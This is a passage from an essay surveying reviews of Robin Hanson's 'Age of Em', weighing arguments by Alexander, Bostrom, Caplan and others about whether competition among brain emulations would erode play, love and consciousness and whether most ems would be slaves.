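But anyone can use this argument. A landowner in 1750 could have used it to defend rank and religion. Alexander could say that the landowner's values were bad, but only when judged by Alexander's own.

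The argument also leaves open how much people may do to defend their values. A Welsh speaker may teach their own children Welsh, but may not stop other people from having children who will speak English. Preventing the em era would prevent trillions of lives that Alexander concedes could be happy. Anyone who gives those lives even modest weight would need a very strong attachment to present values to justify preventing them.

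Alexander phrases this part of his argument as a question and does not say he would try to stop the ems. He highly recommends the book, and much of his alarm is about a later stage, when he expects employers to alter ems into something inhuman.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that he claims less expertise about how valuable the em civilisation would be than about what it would be like. He placed Alexander towards the forager end of his scale of forager and farmer values. Hanson says Alexander dislikes civilisation moving away from the habits of our forager ancestors and does not think that greater numbers, comfort and lifespan make up for it.

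Hanson's main complaint was that Alexander valued leisure so highly that he could not see people absorbed in their work as human, conscious or morally valuable. He found this ironic, because Alexander had a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and also wrote long, careful essays on many subjects. Hanson called him "exactly the sort of person an em economy would want many copies of". He added that most people we now respect and celebrate tend to be workaholics, so we should be able to find value in ems who are equally devoted to work.

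The forager label may explain why Alexander holds his values, but it gives him no reason to abandon them. Hanson's liking for growth and competition also has a history. Alexander had already called his own values provincial and arbitrary, so his argument doesn't depend on where they came from.

Alexander accepts that ems could be happy. If he instead thought they would be miserable because he would be miserable on their schedule, Hanson could fairly reply that Alexander was projecting a forager's feelings onto people selected for different ones. The origin of a value matters more when the value rests on a mistake like that.

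The physicist Richard Jones, whose review Hanson discusses in *Age of Em Criticism*, also asked how anyone knows what forager values were. Few forager societies survived into historical times, and what we know of their values comes from observers with their own biases. Hanson replied that he would rather trust anthropologists about foragers than a physicist's general scepticism.

Hanson's remark about workaholics is a better argument because it appeals to something his critics already believe. If a surgeon who thinks about little except surgery can have an admirable life, then a life is not worthless just because work fills it. This is a good answer to critics who object only to how much ems work.

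It is a weaker answer to Alexander. People can admire monks without wanting everyone to enter a monastery, and a world made up almost entirely of workaholics would lack variety even if each of them had a good life. In the passages Hanson quoted, Alexander was also imagining ems whose employers had altered them until they could think only about the task in front of them. That is more extreme than working long hours, and someone who admires workaholics need not admire it.

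Alexander's own career is also a mixed example. His essays were not part of his job as a psychiatrist. A commenter under Hanson's post asked why ems would have any leisure, meaning time to work on whatever they chose, even if nobody would buy the result. An employer who wanted a psychiatrist might copy Alexander and leave him no time for essays. Another might copy him to write essays, but only on subjects that sold. An em version of him might miss the freedom to choose his work more than the chance to rest.

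Hanson ended by granting that people can reasonably worry about what they would lose as well as what they would gain. In his later survey of reviews, he described the disagreement more precisely, writing that Alexander sees the em world as full of happy, complex creatures but assigns it low moral value. This view will seem strange to someone who thinks such creatures are what makes a world good. It is consistent if things besides happiness and complexity also matter, but Alexander then has to say what they are.

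### Which values would have to survive

Hanson raised this problem himself in later conversations about AI, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Talking with the AI researcher Katja Grace, Hanson described a ladder of increasingly general values. Someone may not mind if a song disappears, as long as people still like hip-hop, or if hip-hop disappears, as long as people still like music. They may not even mind if music disappears, as long as people enjoy something equally complex and difficult. It bothered Hanson that no principle tells us where on the ladder to stop. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they actually value.

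A reader's judgment of the em world depends heavily on how far they climb the ladder from specific values to general ones. Someone who cares about free weekends and foreign travel will think that ems lose a great deal, but someone who cares about people loving each other, taking pride in what they do and understanding the world will think that ems lose much less, since Hanson expects them to keep all of these. Grace is right that nobody has to climb to the top of the ladder. But Alexander defends all his provincial values together, and anyone could give up some of theirs without much regret.

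In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Alexander gave his own list of traits that would make AIs acceptable successors to humanity. He hoped they would be conscious, exist as many distinct individuals, and care about art, science and philosophy, but he did not list leisure. Ems as Hanson describes them would do fairly well by this standard. They would be conscious if an emulation can be, and they would inherit whatever makes people curious or musical. They might do worse on individuality, since a typical clan would have billions of members.

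Alexander admitted he would feel some resistance even to successors who met all these conditions. He imagined a fleet of advanced aliens on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He thought nearly everyone would want humans to win, however conscious and cultured the aliens were, because the aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property. He said he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that did not use force.

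This reason differs from the one he gave in 2016. Loyalty to provincial values could justify resisting ems who harmed nobody, but a complaint about rights would not apply if humans kept their property and lived on their investments, as Hanson forecasts.

Hanson also told Grace, in Lantz's paraphrase, that we should let our descendants choose what they become, as we choose for ourselves. This argument is less persuasive for ems than for children, because lenders and employers would choose which people to copy. Many values would disappear because the people who held them were never copied, without any em having considered and rejected them.

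In another of these conversations, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubted a claim that both Hanson and Alexander rely on, that our ancestors would reject our world. He thought an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock, see much that was good, and on reflection endorse most of our attitudes, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson replied by listing things that would still offend them, such as our neglect of their gods, our lack of respect for elders and our self-indulgence.

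If Mowshowitz is right, past changes are a poor precedent for the em era, because our ancestors would have accepted those changes after thinking about them, while we might think carefully about the em world and still reject it. Alexander seems to have done this, since he considered em life in detail, including its romances, and still would not approve of it.

### How other reviewers judged the world

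Few other reviewers objected on the same grounds as Alexander. More doubted that the world would turn out as Hanson describes, and some did not think such a world would be bad. Nearly everyone praised the book, so a reviewer's praise doesn't show what they thought of the world it describes. Even Caplan, whose main objections concern slavery and human extinction, wrote on Econlib that he was glad Hanson had written it.

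Steven Poole's review in the Guardian, which Hanson quotes at length in *Guardian on Age of Em*, was the most hostile. Poole called the future the book portrays "quite horrific for everyone involved" and found its tone misanthropic. He said he would regard an offer to upload his mind and destroy his body as a threat of murder. He thought the first ems might feel the same way, since they would have human minds, in which case many of Hanson's stranger predictions would fail.

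Hanson replied that a few willing people would be enough to fill the em world, and that each would then earn trillions. This is a good defence of the forecast, but it doesn't answer Poole's judgment, because people's willingness to be scanned doesn't show that they would survive it. Hanson also complained that Poole's dislike of the em world seemed to have turned into dislike of the analysis. He said he did not find that world appalling, and would be "quite disappointed" if seeing it up close changed his mind.

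A 2016 review on Singularity Weblog was closer to Alexander's argument. The reviewer wrote that technology is only a means, and that in Hanson's book "efficiency and effectiveness reign supreme at the expense of all else". The reviewer is objecting to values, but overstates the forecast, since Hanson's ems still have friends, lovers and rituals.

In Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Ronald Bailey's verdict on the ems' world depended on whether one thinks of ems "as our posterity or as alien replacements". He doubted that copies would calmly accept being ended, since each would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. But he thought they would have little chance to rebel if their originals gave them only enough energy and computing time for their task.

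People may answer Bailey's question differently depending on whether they are the ancestors or the descendants. Replying to a review by the academic Steve Fuller, Hanson observed that when people imagine stepping into a Star Trek transporter, only about half see the person who steps out as themselves. When they imagine stepping out, nearly all see the person who stepped in as themselves. He concluded that we identify much more with our ancestors than with our descendants. Ems might therefore see us as their own past even if we don't see them as our future.

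The reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, which notes that such pieces do not necessarily represent its views, saw reasons for both hope and fear. The reviewer was mainly concerned with choice, first explaining that ems would take over because humans chose the transition, and later asking whether we could stop it or change direction. These points are compatible because each person who agreed to a scan and each firm that hired ems would be making a choice, but nobody would have chosen the combined result. The reviewer recommended the book because people who want to influence the future need to know where it is heading if they do nothing.

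### Reviewers who doubted the forecast or the method

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*. His review, *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum 2017), called the book's favourable attitude to ems "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous". He argued that ems would probably trick or threaten humans out of their wealth, leaving humans to die out or scrape by. He also quoted a passage that proposes subsidising technologies to make the em era arrive sooner, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's statements that he is not advocating that era.

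Baum also thought some of the book's extrapolations were strained. For example, Hanson supports a claim about the advantages of large em cities with a popular article on the size of Amazon's data centres. Baum noted that Hanson gives several pages to prediction markets, a way of betting on future events that he has long promoted, and suspected that Hanson had built his own hopes for a more efficient society into his picture of the ems.

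The political scientist Henry Farrell raised a related doubt in Washington Monthly, where he said he thought Hanson assumes that competition quickly finds the most efficient way to organise a society. In real markets, Farrell argued, firms come to resemble each other at least as much through politics and a preference for their own kind as through competition, and better arrangements emerge slowly and in unexpected ways. If he is right, ems might build many different worlds, and an objection to Hanson's may not apply to the others. Farrell also found the book inconsistent about whether ems are free or enslaved.

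The social scientist Paul Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em*, called the book "altogether too optimistic". He counted only two and a half pages on war. Ems would care about status, clan loyalty and control of their own minds, and Musgrave pointed out that disputes over such things are harder to settle peacefully because people find them hard to divide. The threat of war might lead ems to set up a powerful state, making their society very different from the lightly governed one Hanson describes. Designers could try to make ems more peaceful, but peaceful ems would be easy prey for a single predatory em that could copy itself.

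Baum and Musgrave can object without disagreeing with Hanson about values. They think the em world would be worse than he says for reasons he could accept, such as war and the death of humans. They could withdraw these objections if somebody showed that ems would be peaceful and leave humans alone. Alexander, however, objects to the em world even if it turns out as Hanson says.

In Marginal Revolution's *Do I think Robin Hanson's "Age of Em" actually will happen?* (2016), the economist Tyler Cowen answered "no", partly because the neuroscientists he knew had never mentioned such a future. He also argued that if investors expected an em era, it should already affect many prices, including those of 100-year bonds, and he saw no sign of this.

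The point about neuroscientists is stronger than the one about bonds. At an interest rate of 4%, payments due more than 50 years from now make up only about 14% of the price of a 100-year bond. Even if investors saw a one in three chance that ems would arrive in 50 years and make those later payments worthless, the price would fall by less than 5%. A fall that small would be hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that moves bond prices.

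### Reviewers who did not find the world bad

Cowen's disbelief did not make him dislike the book or its world. Five months earlier, in Marginal Revolution's *The Age of Em, by Robin Hanson* (2016), he had called it a challenge to our ideas about where the value of a life lies. He read it partly as a disguised commentary on the present and partly as a theodicy, a defence of God's goodness in a world that contains evil. He thought the ems' situation exaggerates our own, so a reader who finds their lives pointless may have to explain why ours are not. Hanson replied in *My Circus Sideshow* that any world described in enough detail will raise such questions. He accepted that most readers would come to the book to stare at a mixture of the strange and the familiar, as people once did at circus sideshows.

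Peter McCluskey, a private investor who reviewed the book on Bayesian Investor, thought that most ems would be comfortable, so he found it odd that Hanson seemed to present them as poor people who deserve our charity. He preferred the utilitarian argument that donations might do more good by increasing the number of happy ems than by helping today's poor, and thought it deserved more respect and more detailed analysis. He also wanted people to consider how they could improve the em world, and complained that the book gives democracy less than twice as much space as swearing.

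Anders Sandberg spent most of his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* on whether emulation is plausible and on how Hanson builds a scenario. He noted, as critics of scenario planning have, that each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. He did not condemn the em world, but worried more about what might follow it. He agreed with Alexander that an economy combining automation with software workers could be far more terrifying than "merely a posthuman Malthusian world". He feared that whatever gives humanity its value might disappear, even if civilisation kept growing.

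## Whether competition would remove play, love and consciousness

Alexander's more alarming objection, in his Slate Star Codex review, is that Hanson's ems are too human to last. He compares the book to *Star Wars*, in which people still fly the fighters, although anyone who can build a ship that crosses the galaxy could surely build one that flies itself. Film-makers need human characters to keep an audience interested, but employers have no such reason to keep ems human. Alexander expects employers to drug and alter ems until they would "no more fall in love than an automobile would eat hay".

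### Three tweaks

Hanson himself suggests the first step in a passage Alexander quotes, where he says ems may suppress their sexuality with tweaks that act like castration, since sex takes time and attention and ems do not need it to reproduce. The effect might be temporary and under the em's control. Hanson thinks many of the most productive ems might accept such a tweak if it did not make them less productive. Alexander, a psychiatrist, answers that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already has this effect, and he expects the tweak to arrive almost as soon as the em era begins.

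Alexander's second tweak is permanent concentration. Stimulants such as Adderall already make people focus on a task, but they can be addictive and bad for the body. An em has no body to harm, and its employer can reload a saved copy if its mind goes wrong. Engineers could also limit the effect to one brain region. Alexander worries that workers would become physically unable to let their minds drift. He mentions a Zack Davis song about an em who drafts contracts and starts wondering about philosophy, and says the employer could simply raise the dose instead of ending the em.

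The third is wireheading, or stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. Alexander thinks that if ems controlled this stimulation themselves, it would no longer matter whether they had leisure. If their bosses controlled it, ems might never think about anything except the current task, or want to. Employers would have a reason to keep control, because an em that could reward itself at will might stop working.

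Alexander expects these tweaks to improve quickly. Brain research is slow today because it is hard, and usually illegal, to open a living person's head and experiment. With ems, researchers could run a trial on thousands of identical copies and restore any that the experiment ruined. Some people would probably volunteer. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* argued that in a low-wage world some would accept extensive changes to their minds for little more than a promise that they would not end up in abject pain. As with copying, it would not matter much if 99% of people refused.

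Existing drugs have effects close to those of the first two tweaks, but people who take them remain recognisably themselves. Office workers on Adderall still make friends and tell jokes. Alexander's conclusion depends on either the third tweak or a long series of others.

### The ascended economy

Alexander illustrates where this leads with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers support families, and its chief executive wants a bigger yacht. Eventually a mother buys one of the cars and drives her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, which everyone involved wants for the sake of something else.

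Then the company replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a design algorithm and its chief executive with business software. Each change raises profits. Later, its shareholders are banks that lend only to increase their own value, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If every company changed in the same way, the economy could keep opening mines, building factories and settling other planets without anybody wanting the results. Alexander calls this an ascended economy and sees almost no interesting difference between it and an em world that makes full use of tweaks.

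Alexander took the idea from his reading of Nick Land, a British philosopher who writes about the economy as though it had a will of its own. Land welcomes such a future, but Alexander calls it a dystopia. In a follow-up post, *Ascended Economy*, Alexander described his version only as "inspired by" Land, in case he had misunderstood him.

In the follow-up, Alexander also admits that he "probably went too far". The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to those companies, so demand should always lead back to a person, and so should share ownership. He could imagine an exception, in which one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two trade with each other for ever. But nobody wants such a loop, so he thought it would arise only by accident.

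The em economy could become a closed loop that no one enjoys, without any accident. An em on a Malthusian wage spends nearly all of it on hardware and earns it from firms that mostly serve other ems. Hanson's economy is therefore already close to circular, and its value lies in whatever ems enjoy while living in it. If tweaks to their minds removed that enjoyment, the same ems could go on renting the same computers and selling the same work.

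Even so, Alexander says that with "a certain amount of horror-suppressing" one can regard the ascended economy as morally neutral, because its workers would be either unconscious or permanently blissful. He suggests that ordinary humans might live comfortably on their investments in enclaves like those of the Amish, while the economy carried on around them. He ranks this future only slightly below one with a friendly superintelligent AI, and well above what we have any right to expect.

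That leaves out a third kind of worker, one who is conscious and bored but cannot think about anything except work. An employer who could get full output from stimulants would not need to provide bliss too. The word "slightly" also makes sense only if the humans in the enclaves account for most of the value at stake. Hanson counts ems' lives too, so for him a change from trillions of good lives to trillions of neutral ones would destroy nearly everything worthwhile in the em era. If Alexander's forecast is right, the loss would be greater by Hanson's values than by Alexander's.

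### Bostrom's uninhabited society

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, had already described two ways that competition among uploaded minds might go wrong. In the first, engineers learn to separate a mind into modules and combine them with modules from other minds. An upload then stops doing its own arithmetic, because it can rent a better arithmetic module when it needs one. Later it rents modules for language and finally for its personal decisions. Some uploads prefer to keep doing everything themselves, but they are less efficient and lose out. In the end there may be no place for a mind built like a human one, and perhaps no consciousness.

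In the second case, the workers stay conscious but have nothing left to enjoy. Humour, love, games, art and friendship were useful to our ancestors, or were by-products of traits that were. Perhaps the most successful future worker will do nothing but repetitive labour "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom returned to the first danger in *Superintelligence* (2014). Alexander's post *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) quotes Bostrom's description of a society full of economic miracles that contains no conscious being to benefit from them: "A Disneyland with no children." Such a world would be worthless, in Bostrom's view, because nobody in it could be well or badly off. He does not object to machines as such, and in the 2004 paper he says it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

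He raised this possibility to undermine the belief that evolution can be trusted to produce good things because it has already produced some, not as a prediction. A mind's success depends on how well it earns wages or makes copies, and enjoyment survives only if it helps with that or barely gets in the way.

Bostrom considered one reason for hope, that play and display might survive as signals. Only a healthy peacock can survive with the handicap of a large tail, and a witty person may be showing off a good brain. But much display in nature helps animals to attract mates, which uploads would not need to do. Uploads might also be able to prove their qualities with less effort, just as a bank checks a customer's wealth from statements rather than from a Rolex. And some signals have no value in themselves, as when the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest competed for status by destroying their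 wealth in public.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways that minds that enjoy life could lose this competition. They might run out of resources and disappear, or they might keep their numbers but become a shrinking share of the population. Alexander's human enclaves would be an example of the second outcome. Bostrom doubts that they could hold out forever against competitors who want their resources, and argues that if evolution is heading this way, only worldwide coordination could stop it.

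### Why Hanson expects ems to keep their habits

Hanson first answers that engineers could make only small tweaks to a brain they did not understand. He told Horgan that ems inherit their desires from evolution's "spaghetti code", meaning code so tangled that changing one part causes trouble in another. He thinks a working but inhuman mind might not even be possible early in the em era.

Hanson's second answer is that employers would not want to remove most of these habits. In his reply to Alexander, he accused Alexander of having too little respect for what the habits do. People have them because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to throw them out. Breaks make workers more productive, apparently whether or not they are well motivated. Workers whose minds wander pay less attention to the current task but may notice a problem or an opportunity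 that nobody assigned them to look for. Workers who think only about the task often lose out to colleagues who cultivate allies and pay attention to office politics, and love and sex help people form and keep these alliances.

Hanson doubted that Alexander himself would get substantially more done on drugs that made him forget about sex and stick to his immediate tasks. This is plausible for an essayist, whose best ideas may come when his mind wanders from the task, but less plausible for someone who checks invoices.

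In *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland*, Alexander claimed that competition between minds that can edit themselves must remove everything "not directly maximally economically productive", including love, family, art and hobbies. This argument is weak because something can be productive indirectly. A friendship produces no contracts, but it may lead one lawyer to warn another about a mistake. Alexander would have to show that employers could get the warning without the friendship.

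Hanson gives two reasons why ems would keep falling in love. The first, that nobody knows how to stop them, holds only until somebody finds out. The second, that love makes teams work better, would still hold after that discovery, at least until somebody finds a more efficient way to get the same cooperation.

### What rest is worth

The book's fatigue figures give one of these claims a number. To stay level over a day, an em that loses 0.1% of its performance per minute of work and regains 1% per minute of rest needs the two to balance:

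0.1 × minutes of work = 1 × minutes of rest

So it needs one minute of rest for every ten minutes of work. Rest therefore takes up one-eleventh of its time (Hanson rounds this to a tenth), or about 65 minutes of a 12-hour day. The table shows what an employer gets from running the hardware for 12 hours, assuming the same rates hold all day.

| Arrangement | Rest | Output, in hours of work at full performance |
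|---|---|---|
| One em, no breaks | none | 7.7 |
| One em, six-minute break after each hour | 65 minutes | 10.6 |
| Twelve fresh spurs, one hour each | none | 11.6 |
| One em with a tweak that abolishes fatigue | none | 12 |

Hanson is clearly right about ordinary ems, since an employer who cancelled their breaks would lose more than a quarter of the day's output. But a tweak that removed fatigue would raise the output of an em who takes breaks by 13%, which is a large advantage in a market where a lawyer who drafts 10% fewer contracts may not find work.

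Spurs make the tweak less valuable, since it would add only 3% to what twelve fresh copies produce. But spurs need no breaks and would do most em work, so breaks would be useful mainly to the minority of ems who work on long jobs. Rest also does not have to be enjoyable, since the figures would be the same whether an em spent its six minutes joking with a colleague or staring at a blank wall.

### Play in a poor world

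*Play Will Persist*, Hanson's fullest reply on the subject, points out that people played throughout the foraging and farming eras, when most lived near subsistence. Many animals also play, including birds, turtles, lizards, fish and some invertebrates, and nearly all of them live in competitive conditions.

Play also uses an estimated 2 to 15% of young animals' daily calories and distracts them from danger. Harcourt watched southern sea lions attack 102 seal pups and kill 26, of which 22 had been playing just before. This would be stronger evidence if we knew how many of the surviving pups had also been playing. Hanson reasons that play must bring large benefits to be so widespread despite these drawbacks. It lets animals practise skills and discover new ones. Among people, it also builds trust, settles status and lets them hint at things they would rather not say outright. He thinks ems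 would need all of these benefits.

This partly answers Bostrom's argument, because practice and discovery would be useful even if nobody needed to signal. But copying would reduce the need for practice. Every young seal has to learn for itself, whereas one em can have a childhood and an apprenticeship that a million copies remember. Hanson also expects ems to let trusted teammates read the surface of their minds, which might show loyalty faster than years of banter.

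*Play Will Persist* quotes research that gives further reason for caution. Play has declined or disappeared in many groups of animals, and it is most common where food is adequate or abundant. Animals stop playing when they are starving or badly stressed. Ems would not feel hunger, so whether they played would depend a lot on whether they experienced their poverty as a threat or just as a long working day. If most remember a comfortable life and trust their clan, they may feel safe enough to play.

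Hanson has another argument that would apply even if he is wrong about play and ems turn out to be joyless by our standards. People sometimes call a life of nothing but work inhuman. In a blog post, he asked readers whether the workaholics they know have lives worth even a tenth as much as a typical one. He put the value at half or more. Even at a tenth, a trillion em lives would be worth as much as 100 billion typical lives, over twelve times the present human population.

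One reader answered that workaholics often work to rise above other people, which would be difficult for somebody with a billion equally capable copies. Another thought that a life without love and many other human quirks would not be worth living. Hanson assumes in his sum that losing these things makes a life only somewhat worse. If it makes the life worthless, a trillion such lives have no value either. The workaholics we know are also an imperfect guide to emulated minds, since they usually have friends, families and interests outside work, such as music.

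### How fast the changes could add up

Hanson's limit on tweaks applies to each one separately. He also expects about 1,000 useful tweaks to become available. If 100 of them worked together and each raised output by 1%, an em with all of them would be 2.7 times as productive. If each also made the em 0.05 standard deviations less playful, too little for a colleague to notice, the total drop would be five standard deviations, leaving it far less playful than nearly everyone alive today. The effects might not add up this way. Doctors who combine drugs often get diminishing benefits and unexpected harm, and a brain with many interdependent parts might tolerate only a handful of changes at once. Hanson's forecast depends on some limit like this on combining tweaks.

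The amount of time available supports Alexander's argument. Hanson predicts play and thoughtful workers only for "the early em era", and he accepts that our descendants will diverge from us sooner or later. Kilo-em researchers could run a trial lasting ten subjective years in less than four days of objective time. Over the whole em era, they would have one or two thousand subjective years for research. By comparison, most psychiatric drugs are less than 80 years old.

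Progress might be slower than that comparison suggests, because Hanson expects the em economy to grow more through copying than through invention. If the economy doubles every month, a two-year em era contains 24 doublings, which would take 360 years at today's rate of one every 15 years. Even if brain science advanced no faster than this, it would be surprising if ems were still limited to the tweaks available at the start.

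It also matters when most ems would live. If the amount of em experience doubles every month for two years, the first year contains about one part in 4,000 of the total, and the last two months contain three-quarters. So if ems stayed playful and affectionate for 22 months and then lost these traits, most em life would still come after the loss. Hanson's assurance about the early ems is therefore a weak basis for judging a world of trillions, unless the early ems' habits last until near the end.

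Copying would speed up whatever change was under way. A commenter on Hanson's reply imagined an em that does the same work with 10% less processing power. If the hardware to run an em lawyer costs $1 an hour, the hardware for this version costs 90 cents. It could charge 95 cents, pay 5% of that to the researchers who made the tweak, and still cover its costs. No lawyer without the tweak could match the price. With about 8,000 copies working, the researchers would collect roughly $380 an hour, and other laboratories would soon be looking for another 10% saving.

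Evolution is much slower than selection among ems. An inherited trait that gave people 10% more surviving children would need about 94 generations, or well over 2,000 years, to spread from one person in 8,000 to half the population. Among ems, the change could be complete as soon as employers had replaced their existing copies.

But copying would speed up the spread of any useful change, whether it added something to a mind or took something away. If lawyers who daydream catch more mistakes, a tweak that encouraged daydreaming would spread just as quickly. Alexander's argument also requires that most profitable changes would take something away.

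### What evidence would help

Whether workers do better without love, play or wandering thoughts is a factual question. Hanson's claim about breaks has some support. Gilsoul (2021) cites many workplace studies, several based on diaries, that link breaks to recovery, and others in which breaks reduced the risk of accidents. Other research suggests that fatigue is more like a problem of motivation, which a tweak might remove. PsyPost's *Mental fatigue has psychological triggers* describes three experiments on whether goals help people stay focused. In the first, 108 students at the University of Oregon spent 26 minutes reporting where an X appeared on a screen. The researchers concluded that challenging goals can prevent fatigue.

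Twenty-six minutes is too short to settle much, since on the book's figures performance would fall by only 2.6% in that time. A better study would follow people in different kinds of job who take stimulants for years, and count the problems they notice and the colleagues they keep as well as the tasks they finish. If the drugs helped invoice clerks but not designers or managers, Hanson would be right about some ems and Alexander about others.

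An em employer could test whether affection helps a team work by copying the team, suppressing affection in one version, and giving both the same year's work. At a thousand times human speed, they would finish in under nine hours. The length of the test would matter a great deal, because the team without affection might well lead for the first week and fall behind only when a long project went wrong. A one-hour task would end before friendship could help. Spurs, the copies made for short tasks, are therefore the ems most likely to lose affection, although they might still remember having had it.

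An employer could not detect the loss of consciousness by testing an em's work. If an altered em drafted contracts as well as before and still said that it enjoyed the work, the employer would have no commercial reason to ask whether it felt anything. Hanson says he cannot see "thoughtless workers" being the most productive, but a system might think well without being conscious. If so, his argument from usefulness would not show that competition preserves whatever makes an em's life worth anything. Whole emulations are more likely to be conscious, if computers can be conscious at all, because they keep the structure that produces consciousness in people. The risk grows as firms replace parts of that structure with rented modules, and each replacement could look like an ordinary cost saving.

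## Whether ems would be slaves and whether humans would survive them

If employers cannot tell whether an em feels anything, they may not care. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's friend and colleague, expects that most people would not care either. He doubts that ems would be conscious, and he thinks their owners would treat them as equipment. Hanson sees no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves, though he never claimed that none would be. They argued about this in blog posts through 2016 and 2017.

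### Caplan's argument

Caplan (2016) predicts that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argues that human empathy evolved to help people cooperate with each other, so most people would not see ems as human, and the law would not treat them as human either. The first owners would decide whose brains to copy and what situation the copies woke up in, and with no moral or legal barrier, they would choose whatever was most profitable.

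Caplan thinks an owner's only selfish reason to treat a slave well is not knowing what the slave can do. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of the workforce, including people who were doing their best. Past owners therefore often offered rewards as well as threats.

Copying would let an owner find out how much an em can do. The owner could make a few dozen copies of a lawyer, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and record what they achieved. Every later copy would have to match that record or suffer for it. Caplan expects the system to last, because treating ems well would cost more as their numbers grew, and ems chosen for docility would not organise a revolt.

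He does not regard this as a nightmare. If ems are unconscious, humans would be rich and safe, and the ems would feel no pain.

### Whether people would sympathise with ems

In a later post, Caplan (2016) said people would probably treat ems worse than animals, more like characters in a video game. He pointed to episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people's attitudes change as soon as they learn that someone who looks human is a machine.

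In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson answered that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned would think of ems as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody would have to kill them against their will. That is a reasonable point about the volunteers, but it offers ems little protection. Hanson accepts that if slavery were legal, copies of one productive slave could fill every slave's job, so one volunteer who misjudged the future would be enough to supply them all.

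The two also disagreed about a survey that Gray and colleagues published in *Science* in 2007, in which about 2,400 people compared the minds of 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot. A single factor, which the researchers called "experience", explained 88% of the variation in how people rated the characters' mental capacities. It covered capacities such as pain, fear, joy and consciousness, and people were much more reluctant to harm characters who scored high on it. Hanson inferred that people judge minds by adding up many surface clues, of which being made of flesh is only a weak one, so an em who joked and complained like anyone else would seem to have feelings.

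But Caplan (2017) pointed out that the robot scored almost zero for experience, lower than the dead woman. Hanson replied in *Philosophy Vs. Duck Tests* that this robot was Kismet, a machine that pulled faces and babbled, and that people had probably judged it correctly. He offered to bet $10,000 that people would want to avoid hurting more convincing robots, such as the characters in *Westworld*. Caplan (2017) declined, partly because survey answers are a poor guide to behaviour. For example, most people who say they approve of vegetarianism still eat meat. He preferred to bet that no country of more than ten million people would give any AI the right to quit its job.

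More recent evidence somewhat favours Caplan. The Sentience Institute (2025) summarises a newer survey, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), in which 975 people rated 26 entities. They rated AIs low on experience, and rated AIs' ability to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and that of ants. Chatbots can already hold a fluent conversation, so fluency is apparently not enough to convince people that a machine has much of a mind. But the first ems, unlike chatbots, would remember their families, and some of those relatives would presumably recognise them and go to court for them. An em that was one of a billion copies of somebody who died long ago could count on much less help.

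### What the history of slavery shows

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson first replied that most people in history were not slaves, even where competition was strong. Caplan told him to read the research on slavery, and Hanson published a summary of it. *The Future of Slavery* treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights, which an owner can combine in several ways.

Under full control, the owner holds all three and uses pain to force people into work such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Slaves in skilled jobs often had more freedom and kept part of what they earned, and some eventually bought their freedom. An owner could also turn control into a debt, which the worker paid off while choosing where to live and work. Or the owner could sell the slave's freedom to relatives for a ransom.

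Hanson thinks debt would work well enough in place of slavery for most em jobs, which would be complex and easy to sabotage. He expects strong states, rare wars and better credit markets to discourage slavery further, although owners would find it easier to watch ems and stop them escaping. An em that ran short of money could also run more slowly instead of selling itself into slavery.

Robin Hanson said slaves were about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen's *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) called this simply incorrect for the South, where slaves made up at least 25% of the population in Tennessee and 57% in South Carolina. Bradley Hansen also objected to treating indentured servants as temporary slaves, as Robin Hanson had. Robin Hanson had said white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies. Bradley Hansen answered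 that nobody knows the figure, and that in some interviews as many as 10% of former slaves said their father was white.

Bradley Hansen's point about credit matters most for ems. Robin Hanson had suggested that poor credit markets might explain why Southern owners did not convert slaves into debtors, though he thought it more likely that full control produced more on plantations. Hansen replied that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves, so better lending may spread slavery as easily as it replaces it with debt.

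Even with the corrected figures, slaves were a minority in most slave societies, so competition does not automatically enslave everyone. But the share of people enslaved in the past is a weak guide to the share of ems who would be. Hanson notes that most slaves were captured in war, and that their numbers usually fell between wars because raising a child took too long to repay the owner. An em owner could make a trained adult in moments by copying one. Supply would no longer limit slavery, so the outcome would depend on whether slaves or free ems did better work for the money.

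### Whether fear would pay

Hanson argues that threats of pain work only for the most routine physical labour. He takes the few hundred most productive people alive today as the best guide to ems, and nobody motivates them with torture. Caplan replied that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. When workers can't quit, he thinks terror works even for complex tasks. His example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed and quickly built a bomb.

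The Soviet example is weaker than Caplan believes, because it shows that frightened people can do brilliant work but not that fear improved it. The Soviet scientists had American secrets from spies, and Stalin rewarded their success with prizes and country houses. They took about four years to build a bomb. Scientists in the United States, who could resign, had built the first one in about three, although their country was far richer and had not been invaded.

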